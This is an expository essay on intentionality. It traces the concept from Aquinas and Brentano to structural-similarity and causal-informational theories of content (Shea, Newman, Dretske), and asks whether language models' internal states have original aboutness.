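# Intentionality in Minds and Machines: Structural Similarity, Causal Links to the World, and Whether AI Systems Have Them

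## What it means for a state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Thoughts have it, and so do sentences, maps and pictures. Someone who has never been to Peru can believe that Lima lies on the Pacific coast. The belief is a state of that person, presumably of their brain, yet it concerns a city that may be ten thousand kilometres away, and its truth depends on the geography of Peru. Philosophers say that the belief is directed at Lima. Most things are not directed at anything. Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* that an iceberg is not about anything, although a belief can be about icebergs.

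A belief about Lima is puzzling because the belief seems to be in one place and Lima in another. Nothing has to pass between the city and the believer at the moment of thinking, yet the belief would be a different one if it were not about Lima. Philosophers have asked since antiquity what connects a belief to its subject. People now ask the same question about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce fluent text about Lima and have internal states that researchers can inspect.

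### From the scholastics to Chisholm

The word *intentionality* comes from the Latin *intendere*, to aim at or stretch toward. The image of aiming is much older than the technical term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality in Ancient Philosophy*, Plato's *Theaetetus* compares a person with a false belief to a bad archer who misses the target.

Medieval philosophers used the term *esse intentionale*, or intentional being, for the way the form of one thing can be present in another. Thomas Aquinas held that the colour of a wall has real being in the wall, and intentional being both in the senses of someone looking at it and in the air between them. *Three Myths of Intentionality Versus Some Medieval Philosophers* (Klima, 2013) emphasizes the claim about air. It reads Aquinas as treating intentionality as the property of carrying information about something,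 so an animal's tracks have it whether or not a predator ever finds them. The standard example, from Aristotle, is a signet ring pressed into wax. The impression carries information about the ring because the ring produced it and because the two shapes correspond systematically, with each ridge on the ring matching a hollow in the wax. On this view, perceivers differ from wax because they can do something with the information. John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher who disagreed with Aquinas about much else, agreed on this point. He argued that if taking in the likeness of a colour were enough for sensing, air would see.

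In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano revived the scholastic vocabulary for a new purpose, to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. He wrote that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object", which he also called the "intentional inexistence" of an object. For example, to judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love is to love something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* finds three theses in the passage: that mental states are directed at things other than themselves, that the objects of these states have intentional inexistence, and that all mental states and nothing else have intentionality. The third thesis is known as the claim that intentionality is the mark of the mental. Aquinas and Buridan would have rejected it, and it is the thesis at stake when people ask whether machines have intentionality.

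Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that by "inexistence" Brentano meant in 1874 that the object of a mental act exists *in* the act, not that the object may fail to exist. He meant this of every object, because he thought that any science studies only appearances. He discussed nonexistent objects later, in an appendix of 1911. There he remarked that if one thing is larger than another, both exist, and the same holds for causes and effects, whereas a person can think of something that does not exist. He concluded that thinking is perhaps only "quasi-relational". Crane traces the modern problem of intentionality to the tension between these two views.

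In the 1950s the discussion moved to language. Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, proposed to look at the sentences with which people report mental states, and Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, published five years later, gave three marks of such sentences:

- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing in question exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" has this mark. "Diogenes sits in his tub" lacks it, because there must be a tub.
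- Neither the sentence nor its denial settles whether the clause inside it is true. James can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are any.
- Swapping one name or description for another of the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

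Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis was that we can describe the merely physical world without intentional sentences, but cannot describe believing, wanting or perceiving without them (or without some special vocabulary that does the same job). He considered an apparent counterexample, "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12", and dismissed it because the sentence means only that pressing the two keys makes the register produce a slip marked 12. A fair first version of the question about AI is whether anyone could paraphrase "the model knows that Lima is in Peru" as simply.

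The linguistic test has not held up well as a definition. "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" implies that Cicero did so, so it lacks the first two marks. This is not a serious problem for Chisholm, because he required only one mark and the sentence has the third, resistance to substitution. Reports of plain seeing are a harder case, because they can lack all three marks even though seeing seems to be directed at something. For example, anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, since Ajar was Gary under another name. Some sentences also resist substitution without being about minds. If it is a law of nature that all Ps are Q, and everything that is Q also happens to be R, it doesn't follow that it is a law that all Ps are R. The marks are still useful as symptoms of intentionality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the test seems neither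 necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Three ways in which aboutness is peculiar

Behind the symptoms lie three peculiarities of the mental states themselves. People can think of what does not exist. Spanish expeditions searched for El Dorado, though nobody could have camped there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Thought is a direct relation to what one thinks about.
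2. A relation can hold only between things that exist.
3. People sometimes think about what does not exist.

Parmenides, on some readings, gave up the third claim, and the earliest Stoics gave up the second. Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, in effect gave up the second too, since he held that some objects, such as golden mountains and round squares, have properties but do not exist. Bertrand Russell found this intolerable and reanalysed the sentences that seemed to refer to such objects. On his analysis, to believe that Pegasus does not exist is to believe that there is no unique winged horse, which is not a belief about Pegasus. Aristotle gave up the first claim, holding that a change in the body serves as an internal representation between the thinker and the object. Cognitive scientists work with a similar idea. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes how they posit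 entities inside a system that stand for things outside it, in order to explain how the system performs a task.

People can also think of a thing under one description and not under another. The evening star, Hesperus, and the morning star, Phosphorus, are both the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, without making a logical error. Physical relations don't depend on how an object is described, so a probe that lands on the morning star has landed on Venus. In Gottlob Frege's influential explanation, a name has both a reference, which is the object it names, and a sense, which is the way it presents that object. Two names with different senses can refer to the same planet.

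Finally, people can be wrong. Suppose a traveller believes that Lima lies high in the Andes. The belief is about Lima, so it is false, even though the same belief about Cusco would be true. Accounting for such errors is harder than it looks. Chisholm discusses a proposal by the logician Rudolf Carnap, on which the condition a word expresses for a speaker is whatever condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and is willing to call it "Hund" (dog). On this proposal, the fox meets the condition for "Hund", and Karl has made no mistake. Considering only what Karl applies the word to more often than not doesn't help either. If this was the only fox he ever met, and he misjudged it, then the fox fails the condition for his word "Fuchs" (fox), which is absurd. More generally, if we take a state's content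 to be whatever the state actually responds to, we make error impossible by definition.

### Vehicle, content and referent; original and derived

Intentionality is easily confused with intention and intension. An intention is a plan or resolve to act, and is only one kind of intentional state, alongside beliefs, fears and hopes. Intension, with an *s*, is a term from logic. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, so they have the same extension, but they differ in intension. Chisholm offered his marks, which are features of intensional language, as a guide to intentional states.

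It helps to distinguish a representation's vehicle, content and referent. For the belief that Lima lies on the coast, the *vehicle* is presumably some pattern of neural activity. The *content* is that Lima lies on the coast, which determines the conditions under which the belief is accurate. The *referent* is the city. A thought of El Dorado has a vehicle and a content but no referent. "Lima" and "the City of Kings", the name its Spanish founders gave it, share a referent but present it differently. One can be confident about the vehicle and doubtful about the content and referent. Egan takes roughly this position in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. She treats the vehicles in the brain as real and gives a pragmatic account of their content, tying it to the purposes of the people doing the explaining.

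The most important distinction for machines concerns where content comes from. The word "Lima" on a road sign refers to the city because people use it that way. Chisholm quotes an analogy that compares a sentence's meaning to the moon's light, all of which comes from elsewhere. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality. A state has *original* intentionality if it does not get its intentionality from an interpreter or user. The usual argument for the distinction is that derived intentionality must eventually trace back to something that has original intentionality, and that minds are the natural candidate. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, arguing that natural selection produced whatever original intentionality minds have. Even a rough line helps to clarify the dispute about AI. The sentences that a language model prints have at least derived intentionality, because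 they are in English and people read them. The dispute is over whether any state of the model has original intentionality, which John Searle denied to all computer programs.

### What a theory of content has to do

Chisholm and his contemporary W. V. Quine agreed that nobody could translate talk of beliefs and desires into purely physical vocabulary. Chisholm took this to vindicate Brentano, while Quine took it to show that a science of intention would be empty. Many philosophers since have rejected both conclusions and tried to explain aboutness in terms of things that are not themselves about anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared the task to baking "a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". Shea (2018) begins *Representation in Cognitive Science* by acknowledging that there is still no widely accepted theory of how mental representations get their meaning.

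There is more agreement on what such a theory would have to do. It should tell us *which states represent*. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, reports significant controversy over what may count as a representation, and if every effect is about its cause, as Klima's Aquinas held, then a sunburn is about the sun and the notion does little to explain minds. The theory should also *fix what a state represents*. The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature, and if a law ties temperature to air pressure, it varies with the pressure too, so the theory has to settle which of the two the height represents. It should *allow error*, which Carnap's proposal did not. And it should help to *explain behaviour*. Our mistaken traveller packs a heavy coat because of what the belief represents Lima as being like, and a theory on which the belief's content made no difference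 to the packing would miss much of the reason for talking about content.

Two criteria have seemed promising. The first is *structural similarity*, on which a set of states represents a domain when the relations among the states match the relations among the things in the domain, as distances on a map match distances between towns. The second is *input-output grounding*, on which a state represents a thing because of its causal ties to that thing, through both what causes the state and what the state makes the system do. The impression a ring leaves in wax meets a crude version of the first criterion but only half of the second, because the ring caused the impression but the impression doesn't make the wax do anything.

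### Language models

Applying either criterion to AI takes a little knowledge of how a language model works. The account here mostly follows Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between units. It operates on *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. The network turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer then updates these vectors with information from other tokens in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for instance, the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". The temporary vectors that the layers compute for a given input are the model's *activations*, and they are the obvious candidates for vehicles of content. From the last of them the model computes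 a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To produce text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the input and repeats the procedure.

The weights come from training. In *pretraining*, an algorithm gradually adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token in a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on examples of good responses and reward answers that people rank higher or, for problems in mathematics and programming, correct answers. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the pretraining objective that a model only predicts tokens. Post-training also shapes the model, and the goal used to train a system does not fully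 describe the system.

Researchers have two main ways to find out what information the activations carry. One is to train a *probe*, a small separate model that reads a feature, such as a city's latitude, from the larger model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the larger model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see what happens to the output. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased from a model's activations the information about whether words were singular or plural, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

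## Structural similarity and why it is not enough by itself

The structural similarity account of representation is modelled on maps. A metro map straightens most of the railway's curves, but passengers can still find their way with it because its dots are connected in the same pattern as the stations. Perhaps a pattern of relations among brain cells, or among the activations of a neural network, could be about the world in a similar way, even with no one to read it.

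### Isomorphism and looser matches

Suppose a city has one short metro line, which runs from Harbour through Market and University to Airport. The map of it has four dots, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and ink lines that join *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*. Let *f* be the function that assigns Harbour to *a*, Market to *b*, University to *c* and Airport to *d*. Let R(x, y) mean that an ink line joins two dots with no other dot in between, and let S(x, y) mean that trains run between two stations with no stop in between. Then for every pair of dots:

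R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

Four dots make six pairs. The three pairs joined by a line correspond to neighbouring stations, and the other three correspond to stations that are not neighbours. Since *f* is also one-to-one and covers every station, it is an *isomorphism*.

R and S are different relations, one a matter of ink and the other of train services. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, stresses that a structural correspondence preserves a pattern of relations and need not reproduce the relations themselves. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call this second-order resemblance. In a first-order resemblance, the vehicle shares properties with the thing it represents, so a thought about a ripe tomato would have to be red and round, and nobody expects to find that in a brain. In a second-order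 resemblance, the states for tomato, cherry and lime could be any colour, provided that the first two are more alike in some respect than either is like the third.

An isomorphism always concerns particular relations. On our map, neighbouring dots are all two centimetres apart, but Harbour may be 600 metres from Market and the University nine kilometres from the Airport. The map preserves the order of the stops but not the distances between them, so anyone who used it to plan a walk would misjudge how far they had to go.

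A *homomorphism* is a looser match. On the definition Shea adopts, the function may send two vehicles to the same thing, as when two brain cells both correspond to one corner of a room. The standard mathematical definition also requires only one direction of the "if and only if". Whenever R holds between two dots, S must hold between their stations, but S may hold between two stations without R holding between their dots. A map without the line from University to Airport would pass this test because every line on it would match a real service, but a traveller could not infer from a missing line that no trains ran.

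*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) treats similarity as something that can come in degrees. For the metro, a crude measure is the share of pairs on which map and city agree. The map with the missing line agrees with the city on five pairs out of six. Where the relations are graded, like distance, one can compare the distances among the vehicles with the distances among the things. *Structural correspondence* is the general term for all these matches.

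Even a perfect isomorphism may not settle which dot on a map stands for which station. If we reverse the order and assign Airport to *a*, University to *b*, Market to *c* and Harbour to *d*, every line on the map still matches a pair of neighbouring stations, because a line read backwards has the same connections. Adding another relation, say that dots higher on the page correspond to stations further north, would rule out the reversed reading.

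### Reasoning with a stand-in

A traveller who counts the dots between *a* and *d* learns, without boarding a train, that there are two stops between Harbour and Airport. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning. We do something to a stand-in and translate the result back into a conclusion about the thing we care about. The method works because the two share a structure, and it is most valuable when the thing we care about is too distant, too dangerous or too far in the future to try out directly.

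The philosopher Robert Cummins devised a machine that uses structural similarity without anyone to translate. It is a driverless car that gets through a walled track without sensing the walls. Inside the car is a card with a winding slit cut lengthways through it, and a pin sits in the slit. As the car rolls forward, cog wheels on the rear axle pull the card past the pin. Where the slit veers right of centre, it pushes the pin right, which steers the front wheels right, and likewise for the left. If the bends in the slit match the bends in the track, the car reaches the end. If the card was cut for another track, the car hits a wall.

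Shea points out that the car also depends on things other than the card. Somebody has to place the car so that its starting position matches that of the pin, and the cogs have to turn in step with the distance travelled. Given where the car started and how far it has gone, the spatial relations along the card's slit determine which way the wheels should point now. A car that constantly detected its own location and set the pin accordingly would not be relying on the card in this way.

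The example shows why structure has appealed to philosophers who want content to explain behaviour. The shape of the card determines where the car turns right, and the car gets through because that shape matches the track. Structural similarity also allows for error, since a card can be wrong about one part of the track and right about the rest, and the car will go wrong at that part.

### Place cells

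The best-known biological case is in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. The neuroscientist John O'Keefe and his colleagues found that certain cells there, now called *place cells*, fire when a rat is in a particular location. In a square arena, for example, one cell fires when the rat is in the top-right corner and another when it is halfway down the left side. Together, the cells accurately indicate where the rat is.

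This doesn't yet amount to a map, because a rat could use the cells without using any relation between them. For example, it could learn to pull a lever whenever the top-right cell fired. The cells also aren't arranged in the tissue like the places in the arena. Shea argues that the structure that matters is *co-activation*, in which cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The rat probably acquires these connections by exploring, since cells that fire one after the other become associated.

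When the rat rests or sleeps, its current location no longer drives the cells directly, and they fire in sequences of their own. Some sequences correspond to routes the rat has taken. Others occur just before it sets off and correspond to the route it is about to take, often towards a place where it has found food before or has seen someone put food. Shea suggests, as a simplification, that the rat runs through several sequences that end at the food and follows the shortest. (In most models, activity spreads outwards from the goal across many cells at once.) If this is right, the rat uses co-activation among cells as a proxy for nearness among places, roughly as the traveller uses the dots.

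How good is the evidence? The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that little of it shows these sequences causing the rat's choices, as opposed to accompanying them. In his reply Shea cites newer work in humans that points towards a causal role, but he agrees that the matter is not settled. He also accepts a distinction that the philosopher Elisabeth Camp drew between three ways in which a rat might use its place cells:

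- The rat keeps a list of the pairs of places between which it has moved. Co-activation helps to add entries to the list, but the rat plans from the list.
- It runs through chains of co-activation and uses the time that each step takes as a measure of distance.
- Activity spreads over the whole network, so that the relations among many places shape the result at once, as on a paper map.

Shea concedes that co-activation would not represent nearness on the list version, and that much of the data on replayed sequences fits this version. The list version would still be a structural representation because of its chains of co-activation, though only the spreading version would deserve the name "cognitive map". Place cells therefore show clearly what a structural representation in a brain would be like, and it is a well-supported hypothesis that rats use one to plan.

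### Matches come too cheaply

Almost nobody now thinks that a match like the one between the cells and the places is enough by itself to make one thing about another. If it were, a set of states would represent whatever is isomorphic to it. People reject this simple theory of content largely because of an argument that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928. Williams traces the worry about trivial isomorphisms back at least that far.

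Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman's answer was that this would be to know next to nothing. His reasoning can be followed on the metro map:

1. Take the four dots. R holds of the pairs *ab*, *bc* and *cd*, and of no others.
2. Choose any four objects: the Moon, a teaspoon in Oslo, the Eiffel Tower and Lake Titicaca.
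3. Assign them to the dots in any order, say the Moon to *a*, the teaspoon to *b*, the Tower to *c* and the lake to *d*.
4. Define a relation S that holds between the Moon and the teaspoon, between the teaspoon and the Tower, and between the Tower and the lake, and between no other pair.
5. Check the six pairs. R(x, y) holds exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) does, as it must, because we built S by copying R.

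The metro map is therefore isomorphic to the Moon, a teaspoon, the Eiffel Tower and a lake. All that mattered about the objects was that there were four of them. There are 24 ways to assign four objects to four dots, and 64 ways to choose which of the six pairs count as related. Whichever assignment we pick, one of the 64 choices makes it an isomorphism. The same procedure works for a million dots and a million objects, so making the representation more complicated doesn't solve the problem. Russell conceded in a letter that if we are told the world has a certain structure, but not which relations have it, we learn only how many things there are.

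We can also start with a structure in the world and define a relation among internal states to match it. Shea imagines a troop of macaques with a dominance hierarchy and a set of internal states, one for each monkey, paired in any way you like. Some relation among the states will mirror the hierarchy, because we can define one state as "above" another whenever its monkey outranks the other's monkey.

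A natural objection is that Newman's S is just a labelled list of pairs, not a real relation. Logicians define a relation as a set of pairs, but being next to something on a railway seems to be a more genuine feature of the world than being paired with it on Newman's list. The philosopher David Lewis defended a similar distinction between natural properties and relations and all others. Shea thinks that requiring natural relations on both sides would exclude too much, and that a theory of content would need to justify the requirement anyway.

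In 1981, Hilary Putnam gave a related argument about language. Newman's problem arises when we know only the structure, but Putnam showed that reference remains open even if the truth or falsity of every sentence is fixed. Suppose a permutation π shifts each station one place along the line, with Airport going back to Harbour. We can reinterpret the names to match, so that "Harbour" refers to Market, "Market" to University, "University" to Airport and "Airport" to Harbour. We can also reinterpret "is next to" so that it holds between π(x) and π(y) exactly when x and y are neighbours. "Harbour is next to Market" is now about Market and University, and it is still true. "Harbour is next to University" is now about Market and Airport, and it is still false. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, because the change in the predicate's meaning cancels out the change in what the names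 refer to. In Putnam's example, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as before, although "cat" can now refer to cherries and "mat" to trees. Discovering more truths would not settle what the words refer to, since those sentences would also stay true when reinterpreted.

Nelson Goodman raised a different objection to resemblance in the 1960s, when writing about pictures. Resemblance is symmetric, so if a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke also resembles the portrait, but he doesn't represent it. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, yet hardly anything represents itself. Isomorphism has the same defect, because the inverse of an isomorphism is also an isomorphism. The city's railway matches the map as well as the map matches it, but no one would say that the tracks are about the map.

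Some philosophers conclude that resemblance does not make something a representation. Mauricio Suárez, in *Scientific representation* (2003), distinguishes the *means* by which a model represents from what *constitutes* its representing. He argues that scientists often use similarity or isomorphism as the means, but that the model represents its target partly because of the scientists' purposes. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, gives structure a larger role. He holds that a representation can succeed only if it takes over some structure from its target, but he too treats representing as something a user does in a context. Appealing to users may be right for scientific models, but it is not much help with brains, because no user inside a rat intends its place cells to represent anything. If structure is to explain how a state can have original intentionality, something other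 than a user's intentions has to distinguish the structural matches that are representations from those that aren't.

### The correspondence must be exploited

Shea illustrates why structural similarity is not enough with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London. Under some mapping, they already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. Britain still went to great trouble to carry out the Survey of India, because nobody could have used the pebbles to plan a march. On the Survey's maps, a relation that people can easily see, distance on the page, matches one that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

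Shea had proposed in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism contributes to content only if the system uses it. In the book he sets conditions for this, which Williams separates into two questions, one about the system's internal workings and one about its success.

*Sensitivity* is the requirement that the system's internal processing respond systematically to the relation among the vehicles. If neurons differed slightly in hue, some mapping would pair the neurons in your head with things around you so that the relative hues mirrored a relation among those things. The hues would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain takes a difference in hue as its input. The brain's processing does respond to co-activation, since one place cell's firing affects whether the next one fires. "Systematic" means that the processing treats the relation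 the same way wherever it occurs. If co-activation counts as one step of a route for one pair of cells, it should count as one step for the others.

This excludes some tempting correspondences. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can order the calls by the height of the predator. But a vervet that hears the eagle call reacts to it without comparing it with the other two. The dances honeybees use to direct one another to nectar are a closer case, since the dances are clearly organised and similar dances go with similar directions. Even so, Shea argues that a bee deciding where to fly uses a single dance, not a relation between dances.

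The relation among the vehicles must also exist independently of how the system reacts to them. The psychologist Randy Gallistel had a similar idea, "functioning isomorphism", but he allowed relations that hold only by way of an interpretive code, which Shea considers too generous. For example, a device might look up each symbol in a table and produce the response listed there. We could call two symbols "close" whenever their responses are similar, and closeness would then correspond to something in the world. But this would again be a relation invented after the fact, and the device would not be using it.

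*Success* is the requirement on the outside: the system must do well because of the match. Williams supposes that distances in a frog's neural activation space happen to mirror the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may be sensitive to those distances, so that the sensitivity requirement is met. But the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved, so its states aren't about asteroids. (What counts as doing well is a further question, and for systems without biological needs a hard one.)

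Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give this requirement a precise causal reading. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in suitable circumstances, an intervention that changed X alone would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between a rat's internal map and a maze, and Y is how well the rat finds food there. They imagine an experiment in which someone distorts the co-activation among the place cells of a rat that already knows the maze. If the rat exploits the similarity, its performance should get worse as the distortion increases. They claim only that greater similarity helps up to a point, because a map with every detail of the terrain would be slow to use, and an internal model that fitted past experience too closely would predict badly.

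Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's success depends on the similarity between its internal map and the maze. One could object that the map alone causes the success, since the experimenter interferes only with the rat's brain. They reply that this confuses what the rat does with how well it does. The map explains why the rat turns left, but whether turning left gets it any food also depends on the maze. If the experimenter distorts the map and leaves the maze alone, the rat gets lost. If the experimenter also rebuilds the maze to match the distorted map, the rat behaves differently but eats just as well. The reply seems right, because of the four combinations of original or distorted map with original or rebuilt maze, the rat does well only in the two where map and maze match. Predicting its success therefore requires knowing how well the map fits the maze.

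Shea adds that the correspondence must explain success in an *unmediated* way. Suppose the city's engineers laid a cable alongside every stretch of metro track. The metro map would then correspond to the cables as well as to the railway. Passengers would still succeed because the map matches the railway, and its match with the cables would be a by-product.

Exploitation deals with Newman's problem directly. The relation between the Moon and the teaspoon has no bearing on whether anyone gets to the airport, so the map does not represent it. Exploitation also explains Goodman's asymmetry, because the rat uses its place cells to get around the arena and not the reverse. Putnam's argument is harder to answer. He would say that "explains" and "causes" are just more words in our theory, as open to reinterpretation as "cat". Lewis answered that a causal condition on reference requires the causal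 relation itself to hold in the world, not merely that our sentences about causation come out true. A reader who finds this convincing can accept that nearness explains the rat's arrival and that its permuted counterpart does not. But Lewis assumes that some relations really do explain and others don't, which is much of what the appeal to natural relations was meant to establish.

Other human capacities may meet both requirements. People differ in which objects they find similar, and one study that Shea cites found that each person's pattern of brain activity predicted the judgements particular to that person. This suggests that people judge similarity by using distances between patterns of activity. Counting shows how a usable structure can develop. To a small child, "one", "two" and "three" are unrelated sounds. Once the child has learnt them by rote, each word tends to prompt the next,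 and the child has a sequence they can use that matches the order of the numbers.

### Whether structure still does the work

Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, argues that defenders of structural similarity face a dilemma. If they define structural representation loosely, too many things count as representations. Adding conditions can exclude these cases, but the stricter definition may then succeed because of those conditions rather than structural similarity, in which case the conditions have replaced the original theory.

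He illustrates a loose definition with a cricket that flees from bats. Suppose a cell in its ear is on when there is ultrasound and off when there is none. The cell fires, say, fifty times faster when on than when off, and ultrasound has a far higher frequency than ordinary noise. The relation between the cell's two firing rates thus mirrors the relation between the two kinds of sound, and the cricket escapes because the cell is in the right state at the right time. If that counts as exploiting a structural correspondence, then any *detector*, meaning a state that responds to a certain stimulus, is a structural representation. Morgan (2013) drew this conclusion in *Representations gone mental*. It would be a problem for anyone who hoped that structure would distinguish map-like states from mere triggers.

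The usual example is a thermostat in which a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the furnace on or off. The strip's possible shapes mirror the possible temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this mirroring plays no part in how the thermostat works. They argue that we could scramble the shapes, so that the one for 33 °C was closer to the one for 17 °C than to the one for 34 °C, and the device would still work if each shape set the furnace correctly. This is true of a device that treats each shape separately, but it is less convincing for an ordinary thermostat, where the strip has to bend steadily in one direction to close a contact at the chosen temperature. Whether a detector relies on structure seems to depend on how it is built.

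Artiga himself suggests a better way to exclude the cricket. Someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe uses the fact that each dot stands for a city, but also uses the relations between the dots to find out about the relations between the cities. We can similarly require that a system use the relation among its vehicles, and not only each vehicle separately. The cricket doesn't meet this requirement, because it responds to the cell being on but doesn't use the relation between on and off. The requirement also fits Shea's reading of the vervets and the bees.

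Some philosophers also require the structure to be rich, while Gładziejewski and Miłkowski emphasise internal control of behaviour. They compare a woman who knows her way across a city, and turns left whenever she sees the church, with a newcomer who follows satellite navigation. The church controls the first walker's turn, and the device's stored map controls the second's. A system with such a map can also use it *off-line*, to plan a trip next month or consider one it will never make, which a system that merely reacts to its surroundings can't do. Artiga worries that if we need richness or off-line use to get a plausible class of representations, then perhaps these are what matter, and "structural representation" is a loose label for several different things. Shea doesn't require off-line use for representation. He thinks it lets a system do more with its representations, and that simpler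 systems have them too.

Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, report an argument from information theory that strengthens this doubt. The philosopher Stephen Mann argues that organising a set of vehicles can let it carry more information than the vehicles alone, but that some unstructured set could always carry the same amount. Mann suggests looking to computation for the difference between structured and unstructured sets, because structure might make a hard problem tractable.

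Suppose an arena is divided into a ten-by-ten grid of spots. A rat could in principle store a table of the right first step for every combination of start and goal, which would take 9,900 entries. A map of the same arena needs only the 180 links between adjacent spots and a way of searching them. Either would get the rat to its food. But if a wall blocked one of the links, the rat with the map would have to change only that link, while the rat with the table might have to correct many entries. Artiga could answer that the search now explains the rat's success. It explains part of it, but the search finds good routes only because the links match the arena. If the links were scrambled, the same search would lead the rat astray. In that case, the structure is one part of an explanation that also needs the processing.

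Another objection to giving structure a role is that the rat is really relying on correlation. The rat learnt its co-activation links by exploring, so a strong link between two cells makes it more likely that the corresponding places are close, and perhaps that is all the link represents. Shea grants that such links usually carry this information, but he argues that this doesn't show the rat uses them for it, since a state can carry a lot of information that a system never uses.

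Correlation between a place cell's firing and the rat's location does seem indispensable for determining which location the cell represents. A square arena has eight symmetries, counting rotations and reflections, and each takes neighbouring spots to neighbouring spots. Co-activation among the place cells therefore matches nearness in the arena equally well whether a particular cell stands for the top-right corner or the bottom-left. This ambiguity doesn't depend on arbitrarily chosen objects or gerrymandered relations, and a more accurate map of the arena would have it too. On Shea's account, the cell represents one corner rather than the other because it fires when the rat is in that corner and not when it is in the other.

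## Being triggered by the thing represented

A photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin named Trudy, raises the same difficulty as the place cells because its structure matches both sisters' faces equally well. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces much of the current interest in such causal ties to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe.

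The simplest theory of this kind is that a mental state represents whatever causes it. This can't be right, because a blow to the head might set off the same neurons as a dog. Defenders therefore hold that a state represents what *reliably* causes it, but they disagree about what reliability is. Jesse Prinz, whose definition Artiga (2012) discusses, requires that for a concept to represent dogs, dogs would cause it, other things being equal, in all the nearby possible situations in which the thinker has it. One dog that set it off by a fluke would not be enough. Other philosophers define reliability in terms of probability, which makes the theory precise enough to test with numbers.

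### Dretske's theory of information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) is the best-known version. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats its central definition, which we can write as follows:

r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

The signal *r* might be the position of the needle on a fuel gauge, *s* the tank, and F the property of having petrol in it. The needle carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the needle's position, there must be some. The letter *k* stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers, and someone opens the top drawer and finds it empty. They learn that the key is in one of the other two drawers or, if they already knew the middle drawer was empty, that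 it is in the bottom one.

The probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence, not a coincidence. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in because it would have read differently if that room had been warmer. It carries no information about a room in another city, even if both rooms happen to be at 22 °C.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry the information that the ball is red and the information that it is large, but not the information that it is red and large. Copying would also become unreliable. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable, so C could fail to carry the information that A even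 though each step met the threshold. Dretske thinks this would make the flow of information impossible, and his *xerox principle* rules it out: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Finally, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and too weak for knowledge. Knowing that a ball came from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones isn't enough to know that it is red.

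Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected mainly to this requirement of the book. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, add that it is extremely difficult to find two states in nature where one makes the other certain. Dretske answers that we always judge a signal against a background we treat as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but an engineer who calls the instrument reliable gives that possibility a probability of zero. Dretske admits that deciding which possibilities to ignore is partly pragmatic, and argues that our concept of knowledge is partly pragmatic too. This is awkward for anyone who wants to explain original intentionality, because the theory was supposed to work without an interpreter who makes such decisions.

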